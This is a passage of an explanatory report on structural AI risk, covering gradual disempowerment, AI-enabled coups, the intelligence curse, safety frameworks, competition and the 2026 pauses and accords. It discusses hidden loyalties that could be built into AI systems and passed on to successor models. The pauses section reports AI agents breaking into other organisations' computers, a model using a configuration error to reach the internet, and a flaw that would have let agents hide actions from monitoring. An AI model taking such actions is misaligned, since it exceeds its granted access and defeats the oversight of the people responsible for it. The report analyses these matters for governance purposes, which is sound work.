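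Several follow-ups make the idea more precise without testing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear. Its flowchart runs from more capable AI, through wide adoption and the loss of paid work, to people who can't afford basic necessities. The chart follows the economic part of the argument, so it leaves out most of the feedback from culture and the state. The paper concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream of the AI itself, in how society integrates it and meets people's needs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds short-sighted policymaking as a possible cause.

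*Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička reviews two accounts related to gradual disempowerment. In the first, Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that slowly weaken society until some event makes it collapse. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no such event, because it could end with every institution still running. In the second, Ishizaki and Sugiyama model AI improving itself until it reaches a technological singularity, but they assume that nothing except limited resources interferes. That assumption leaves out the political and economic reactions on which the disagreement about gradual disempowerment depends.

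*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military AI. It suggests that, with such a framework, long-term studies or forecasting methods might detect a loss of human control before the worst effects occur.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the most direct attempt at measurement, studies individuals' real-world use of language models. It looks for "situational disempowerment", which occurs when people come away with a distorted view of reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Deferring to an AI doesn't count by itself, since taking good advice can serve a person's aims. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) lists three factors that amplify these patterns: treating the AI as an authority, becoming attached to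 it and relying on it. It matches these factors with the aims of a course on using AI, but the author did this afterwards and knows of no evidence that understanding how AI works makes people less likely to treat it as a person.

*Who's in Charge?* connects individual and society-wide disempowerment by arguing that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. In the meantime, how those assistants affect their users' judgement would shape who holds influence. But either kind of disempowerment can happen without the other. People could keep their judgement even if no employer needed them, or many could let a chatbot make their romantic decisions while their government still depended on their taxes.

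## Is AI-driven concentration of power a structural risk or a form of misuse?

Tom Davidson doubts that AI could slowly take power from everyone, but he thinks a few people might use it to take power from the rest. He makes that case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A coup looks like misuse because specific people carry it out, but *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI would remove an obstacle that has stopped many would-be dictators. This would change the situation of every leader, including those with no plans to seize power.

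### Why coups need accomplices

Nobody can seize a country alone, because soldiers have to follow illegal orders, officials have to process them, and most of the public has to put up with the takeover. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, they failed within days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson and his co-authors think that AI systems more capable than people could do the work of those soldiers and officials, and wouldn't refuse unless somebody had designed them to. One person or a very small group could then carry out a coup, even in an established democracy.

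Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI reduces the number of accomplices to five, the chance is 77%. Real officers watch each other and often join whichever side seems to be winning, and the more they do this, the less their number matters. But plotters still have to persuade officers that the coup will succeed, which they wouldn't have to do with machines.

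*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways in which AI could make this possible.

| Risk factor | How it could work | Who could exploit it most easily | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforces loyal to a leader | A president replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally | Heads of government and military commanders | Rules requiring government AI to follow the law and not serve one person |
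| Hidden loyalties | A company's leaders build a secret allegiance into military robots that pass the army's security tests | Leaders of AI projects | Audits for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several suppliers |
| Exclusive access to capabilities | A few insiders have AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design | Senior people in AI companies or government | Sharing the best systems with several independent parties, and more oversight of AI projects |

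If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could also pass on hidden loyalties, and few people would be in a position to notice.

A group with these advantages could take several routes to power. It could turn a country's armed forces against the government. An elected leader could dismantle courts, elections and the free press step by step, without military force. Or a group could build a force of its own, for example by using AI to design new weapons and run the factories that make them. The last route is the most speculative, since a government would have to miss or tolerate a private army while it was being built.

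*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post shared from Forethought's newsletter, gives a rough estimate of a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Heads of government account for more than half of that, most likely because an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI or because an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8%, mainly because their own government would probably notice and could stop them.

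These figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. They also assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control intend. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk from these routes at about 9%. The ranking is more useful than the total, because it suggests that monitoring only AI companies would miss most of the risk.

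### States that no longer need workers

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could concentrate power without anyone planning a coup. In their view, states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten whoever is in power by voting or revolting. If AI does the work, taxes and profits no longer depend on people, so schools, salaries and welfare stop being good investments. Unlike gradual disempowerment, this process can leave some people firmly in charge.

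Drago and Laine start with a hypothetical company that can buy an AI system that does junior analysts' tasks 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year. The company first stops hiring juniors, then lays people off in a bad year, and later automates its managers. A chief executive who likes her staff could refuse to automate, but competitors who did would take her customers.

Their main evidence about states is the resource curse: countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. A government funded by oil needs only enough workers to get the oil to the ports. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

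But resource wealth can have very different results. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Oman reduced child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while the comparable figure in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats spend oil money on their people when they face a credible threat of revolt.

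This complicates the economic argument, since the two countries had similar revenue but only one ruler had reason to be afraid. It also connects the intelligence curse to coups. Oman's sultan had oil and didn't need taxpayers, but he still needed soldiers and a quiet population. AI could remove both needs at once. Drago and Laine expect states with advanced AI to detect nearly every threat early, and they think cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless.

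Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They think the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. But Norway treats its citizens very well, so a change in revenue alone couldn't show that a government had stopped caring about people. Tracking revenue together with spending on schools and health would be better.

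*Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes and colleagues, 2024) offers a longer historical comparison, which Drago and Laine use to argue that states can't freely choose how to organise themselves. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Whether military AI is more like bronze or iron depends on who can get it. Drones are cheap, which makes them a bit like iron, but the chips and data centres behind the best AI are expensive.

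### Monopoly in AI markets

The older worry is that AI will concentrate power in companies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave monopoly as one of their examples in 2019, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests that AI could favour big firms by making it easier to coordinate inside them. Large firms often become slow and wasteful because managers can't keep track of everything. If AI can, a firm may be able to keep growing past the point where it would once have stalled.

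Drago and Laine expect AI developers to gain the most. A company whose AI could do any job could charge every other business for using it and also compete with those businesses. They propose spreading AI widely, whereas the windfall clause would have let a company win and then share the profits.

The market figures so far are less extreme, even in cloud computing, where three companies have about two thirds of the market. American antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares, and their 2023 guidelines call a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. If the three companies had 22% each and many tiny firms shared the rest, the total would be about 1,450, though a more lopsided split could take it above 1,800. Cloud computing is concentrated but isn't a monopoly. Its market shares also don't measure how far ahead the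 best AI model is, which matters more for a coup because a company with a modest market share could have exclusive access to a dangerous capability for several months.

An AI monopoly makes coups easier because an army can't buy its AI from several independent suppliers if only one company makes anything good enough. Competition policy can therefore protect against coups, though more competitors may also increase the pressure to cut safety testing.

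### Who would have to behave better?

Monopoly is clearly a structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. If the leading developer decided to stay small, the next one would have the same costs and the same advantages of size. The intelligence curse is structural too, because a single employer or government that chose to be generous would still face pressure from its rivals. Drago and Laine think a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind states that didn't.

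Coups are harder to classify. If a would-be dictator changed his mind, his coup wouldn't happen, so the coup itself is misuse. Google DeepMind's definition of structural risk excludes harms that one person could have prevented, so the coup would also be misuse under that definition. Over a longer period, though, the classification depends on whether many people are tempted to seize power or only a few.

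Suppose a country has ten leaders in a row, and each has a 3% chance of using AI to seize power permanently. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 26%. Replacing one of them with somebody who would never try lowers it only to 24%. If leaders instead still depended heavily on human cooperation, and this cut each one's chance to 0.3%, the total would fall to about 3%. But if one leader has a 20% chance and the other nine have 1% each, the total is 27%, and keeping that one person out of office cuts it to less than 9%.

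*AI-Enabled Coups* warns of a capability that would be available to whoever happened to be in charge, and that would make a coup more likely to succeed for people who might never have considered one. That supports calling the risk structural, even though each coup would be an act of misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* allows for this overlap.

Grey and Segerie count concentration of power among systemic risks, meaning risks that nobody intends. That category fits a monopoly but not a planned coup, though they acknowledge that most real risks combine several causes. Hendrycks and colleagues had put permanent concentration of power under malicious use, which leaves out concentration that nobody plans.

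A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* offers a finer scale, taken from law. It distinguishes intending a harm, knowing it will follow as a side effect, knowingly risking it, failing to see a risk one should have seen, and causing it by true accident. A coup falls in the first category. A finance minister who closes schools because graduates no longer bring in taxes falls in the second, since he knows that people will lose opportunities but doesn't aim for that. Punishing him would probably achieve little, because the next minister would have the same budget.

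### Safeguards that bind whoever is in charge

If AI changes what any leader can do, voters and security services can't rely on identifying one bad leader, and people need checks that work without knowing who will abuse power. Most of the safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* work this way. Auditors can look for hidden loyalties in AI systems without suspecting anyone in particular, and an army that buys its AI from several suppliers is harder for any one supplier to subvert.

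Such checks are hard to introduce, as Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains. In today's armed forces, no single hack or illegal order can cause catastrophe, because officers and soldiers use their own judgement in very narrow circumstances. If autonomous systems replace them, control could collapse to a single point at the top. Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought, draws on how nuclear states protect their weapons and proposes three safeguards:

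- Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders, which cryptography can authenticate.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one commander or computer can control, and avoids a weakness shared by every system.
- Soundness of command means checking the orders themselves, by requiring several people to approve them or by having someone further down refuse illegal ones.

Commanders have good reason to adopt integrity and containment, which protect their control from hackers and misaligned systems. They often resist soundness because it limits what they can do, and adopting it usually requires their agreement. A leader planning a coup might welcome strong authentication, since it would stop anyone else from taking over his robots. Soundness matters most for preventing a coup, but it is the safeguard that the person in charge has the least reason to accept. It may be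 easier to introduce before armies have replaced many soldiers with robots, while the people who would lose their say can still object.

It is also hard for a machine to check whether an order is legal. An AI that refuses any order it thinks is illegal could block a coup, but it could also block a lawful order during an attack, and its designers would decide how it interprets the law. Requiring a second person to approve the use of force avoids some of these problems, as long as the leader can't choose that person.

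### Rivals, institutions and control

Rival companies and countries might stop anyone from getting too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in a 2025 study, cited in the Common Dreams opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage it, including by attacking data centres. Such sabotage would itself be dangerous. Foreign governments that could stop a bid for world domination might still do nothing about a coup inside another country. Fear of rivals is also a common argument for putting one person or project in control.

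A stronger objection is that institutions can prevent AI from concentrating power. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Courts, parliaments and journalists can also resist a leader long before he controls enough machines to ignore them, and armies replace equipment slowly. But these institutions depend on people to carry out their decisions. If AI systems loyal to a president run the police, a court's ruling against him may go unenforced. The objection therefore holds while people do those jobs, and its strength depends on how fast AI replaces them.

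Drago and Laine also warn that measures to protect against AI could themselves concentrate power. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a global body that could decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters, and concedes that this might make takeover risks worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of a catastrophic plot. Drago and Laine think governments won't adopt such measures in ordinary times but might after a disaster that people could clearly trace to AI. They cite the Soviet Union as a warning, because a dictatorship that was supposed to be temporary gave Stalin his power.

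They propose that governments first pay for defences against AI-enabled catastrophes, as the American programme Operation Warp Speed paid for Covid vaccines, so that there is less reason to lock AI down. The next steps are to spread AI widely, especially tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them, and to make institutions more answerable to the public. A government would still have to enforce some of the defences, such as checks on customers who order DNA and tracking of purchases of dangerous biological materials. The disagreement is partly about how much central control is safe, and a rule for a few chemical suppliers gives an official much less power than a veto over all AI training. Spreading AI more widely would also help some malicious people, and it would work against hidden loyalties only if somebody outside the developer could inspect the models.

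### What people have done about it

Forethought has done much of the research on AI-driven concentration of power, and it continued to publish on the subject in late 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, invited grant proposals on it in 2024. In the institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago described the privacy-preserving approach of Workshop Labs, a company he co-founded.

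Anthropic uses a constitution, published in January 2026, to shape the behaviour of its Claude models. It instructs Claude to refuse to help any group seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself, and the company hopes such refusals can replace the ones that soldiers and officials used to make. This directly answers the central claim of *AI-Enabled Coups*, but Anthropic trains the model and could change the instruction, so outsiders would need to check both the instruction and the training. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent auditors permanent access like that of the company's own employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. They were responding to safety risks in general, so it isn't clear that the auditors will look for hidden loyalties.

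Governments have done less. The EU's code of practice lists concentration of power only among its secondary examples of systemic risk, so a developer can consider it and then set it aside. California's SB 53 covers several kinds of catastrophe, but its definition mostly leaves out coups directed by people. President Trump said in September 2026 that the only control AI needs is a strong, smart president. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House later that month created no supervisory body, according to Common Dreams' *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*. The accord might improve safety inside the companies, but it does not limit what a president could do with their systems.

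## Can rules for single models hold when developers compete?

Companies had already promised much of what was in the White House accord in their safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out how it will handle dangerous abilities in its own models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had one, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

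In a typical framework, the company names a capability that would make a model dangerous (the threshold), tests its models for it, and promises safeguards once a model reaches it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. For a model that reaches it, Anthropic promises software filters on dangerous requests, controls on the few users exempt from the filters, and protection against theft.

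Developers' safety policies differ in their details. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other companies, while Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophes. Promises to stop are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it isn't clear who makes the final decision.

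Each framework covers one company's models, but the safeguards cost time and money that competitors may not spend.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic originally wrote that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to pause training temporarily "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise, but Anthropic addressed competitors in every version.

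| Version | If safeguards weren't ready | What competitors could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, after consulting governments |
| 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | Anthropic would not train or deploy the model | It might lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
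| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did less. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. It kept the safeguards it already had. The main loss is in future security, because protection against theft by governments is now only Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry.

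Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this with a structural argument. Total risk depends on many developers, so if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would "set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

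This argument is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, with Anthropic as the agent whose better behaviour wouldn't help enough. They concluded in 2019 that rules should bind all competitors together. Anthropic agrees and recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of every relevant frontier developer. But it also uses the argument to loosen its own promise, which is the danger Rohin Shah saw in the word "structural".

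Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches them. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams.

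Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. If a rival with weak safeguards is a month behind, Anthropic hasn't promised to wait, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old one. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause. They like the new reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it went ahead despite the risks, though the company mostly judges itself. They worry most that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

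In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes the appendix on competitors.

### Competitor clauses in other frameworks

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations compared their risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly:

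- Anthropic had the clause from its version 2 policy.
- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and stay more protective than that developer.
- Google DeepMind may lower its security if publicly available models with similar abilities have weaker security.
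- Meta treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario wouldn't happen without that particular model.
- Microsoft and Amazon consider how much a model adds to tools people already have. Microsoft explicitly includes models whose developers have released them openly.

A terrorist who can already get help from one chatbot gains little from a second, but a company can apply this reasoning only if it knows how capable its competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are. In May 2025 Anthropic wasn't sure whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a capability threshold. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, so a competitor may underestimate them and mistakenly lower its own.

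Even with perfect information, a company that lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's can increase the total risk. Suppose one company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice and has a million users. If a second company with two million users drops its safeguards to match, three times as many people are exposed, although neither chatbot is worse than the other. A second poorly protected model may also help terrorists, who may not know which model is the least protected or may get more from combining two. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. Williams and colleagues add that structural risks might also grow with each additional risky model in use.

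Standards could fall in at least two ways. In a "race to the bottom", one careless company sets the level for everybody. In the slower "boiling frog" case, each company adds an amount of risk it thinks too small to matter. If six companies in turn each raised the total risk by 5%, the total would rise by 34%. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had more fatal crashes.

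The law doesn't clearly rule this out for AI. Under the EU's code of practice, developers appear to be allowed to compare their security with that of openly released models, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for other safeguards. State laws such as SB 53 require large developers to publish a framework, but the developers write it themselves.

### What a rule for everyone changes

A simple example with invented numbers shows why one company's promise is fragile. Companies A and B can each test a model fully or cut the tests short to release it sooner. The table gives the value of each outcome to each company, including its share of the harm from any disaster.

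| | B tests fully | B cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 25, B gets 65 |
| A cuts its tests | A gets 65, B gets 25 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

A gains 15 by cutting its tests whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut their tests and end up with 40, although both would prefer 50. A fine of 20 for cutting tests would solve the problem, because neither company could then gain by cutting them. Each company can want this fine, as long as it also applies to the other.

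A conditional promise could also work. If A promises to test fully only while B does, and B knows that A can see what it is doing, B gets 50 by testing fully and 40 by cutting its tests. Competitor clauses might make companies more careful, but only if the companies can check on each other. If B can cut its tests in secret, it can still get 65. If A wrongly believes that B has cut its tests, both end up with 40.

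### Does competition leave developers a choice?

Dafoe gives a more general version of this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. A well-known line in the history of technology says that technology only opens a door and doesn't force people to do anything. Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may be free to ignore a new technology at first, but if one of them uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

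Dafoe's doctoral research was about technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes history largely regardless of what people want. He mentions the spread of farming as a trend that is hard to explain by people's wishes alone, since it probably made the typical person's health and welfare worse for a long time. Many historians and sociologists of technology objected to determinism because, when they examined particular inventions closely, they found people arguing and making choices. Critics of AI companies similarly say that talk of inevitable progress discourages citizens from demanding alternatives.

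Dafoe thinks these historians and sociologists were answering a different question, since close study of a few decisions can't explain patterns that last for centuries. He also thinks people who want to change history should avoid efforts that the system will fully counteract. This is good advice, but it doesn't show whether AI is such a case. The mechanism he describes also takes time, so a company could resist it for a while before losing its place.

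Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and his team's work led to its safety framework. According to excerpts collected by Williams and colleagues, DeepMind writes in the framework that its security recommendations will "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". DeepMind therefore seems to accept much of the argument.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two leading companies stopped some of their work without any agreement with their competitors. The background was a series of incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' computers without permission. The most serious was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a large number of OpenAI's agents.

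| Company | What it stopped | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to prepare them for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks for the riskier environments, disclosed on 31 August |
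| OpenAI | All other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | After an incident on 20 September, until 1 October |

The August dates come from OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India reported the date and scope of the September pause, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the date it ended. The pause therefore lasted at most eleven days.

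That pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed before training resumed. But METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

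These pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't remove all choice. Anthropic stopped some of its work only six months after dropping its promise to pause. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release could cost the company more than a short break in training would.

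These pauses are weaker evidence against Dafoe's argument. They were mostly short and partial, and a company whose agents have just broken into other people's systems has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. A harder test would be a company that delayed for many months because of a risk that fell mostly on outsiders, while a competitor caught up. None of these pauses met that test, and nothing obliged other developers to stop too.

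### Calls to slow down together

In July, industry staff called for coordination in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised the first step, access for outsiders, but the other steps came with no commitment. Sam Altman also agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, posted that Amodei was right.

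The first step depends on goodwill, since a company can withdraw an invitation. But it could make the second step easier by giving competitors some of the information they lack. If evaluators reported publicly on every developer's safeguards, a company could tell whether its rivals were keeping an agreement. The evaluators would need permission to publish unfavorable findings, though, and would have to work at the least careful companies as well.

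According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay is a fair example of a company acting alone, but it supports his conclusion only if every developer would be equally cautious, and coordination is meant for cases where one isn't. His doubts are also a practical obstacle, because the other companies have less reason to slow down if Meta won't.

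In a 22 November essay quoted by VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such a law would bind every developer in the United States, but the administration opposes anything close to it.

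### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), both written by law firms, describe four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, for example to stop them getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
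2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that reads the audits and makes the company fix the problems.

On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January.

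Shared dates help a little, because no signatory has to pay for an auditor while the other five do nothing. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement mechanism. Each company hires its own auditor, and none of the four layers sets a pace for development. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have frameworks with competitor clauses, did not sign. The accord therefore depends almost entirely on goodwill, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly, and those meetings could lead to something stronger.

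Existing law comes closer to a rule for every developer. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that signed the accord, told customers about its audits and then didn't carry them out might face a claim of deception. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. The group is considering how liability laws could apply to AI companies and is due to report within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

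If courts made developers pay for the damage their agents do, every company would have a reason to test, whatever its competitors did. Liability works best for harms with an identifiable victim, such as a break-in, and would do much less about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. Ferguson has also warned companies against using safety concerns to win regulation that keeps competitors out. His concern is reasonable, but it could make an agreement to slow down harder to reach, because antitrust law already limits what rivals may agree to.

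### The United States and China

American rules can't bind Chinese developers, so part of any remedy has to be international. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed its aims before he travelled to Shenzhen for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping that month. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

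After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This is broader than the statement about nuclear weapons after Xi's 2024 meeting with Biden, but VOA notes that the governments did not include it in any written statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces had been trying to use AI to decide and act faster than their opponents. Bob Work described the same incentive on the American side in 2019. Liao also warned that commanders under pressure could trust a machine too much unless there are clear limits on what it may decide.

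The understanding on military AI sets only a vague limit and has neither the monitoring nor the penalties that Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought such agreements need. Each government has to trust that the other isn't automating decisions in secret, and each would still fear being slower than the other.

The incident channel needs much less trust. If an AI agent from one country mistakenly attacked computers in the other, both governments would benefit from a quick explanation, even as rivals. The channel would give a frightened government one less reason to assume the worst, which the research on nuclear war identifies as a structural cause of escalation. It wouldn't reduce the pressure to build more capable models first. Washington still restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though it allows some under licence, and Trump said after the Shenzhen talks that he opposed any "globalist regulation"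 of superintelligence.
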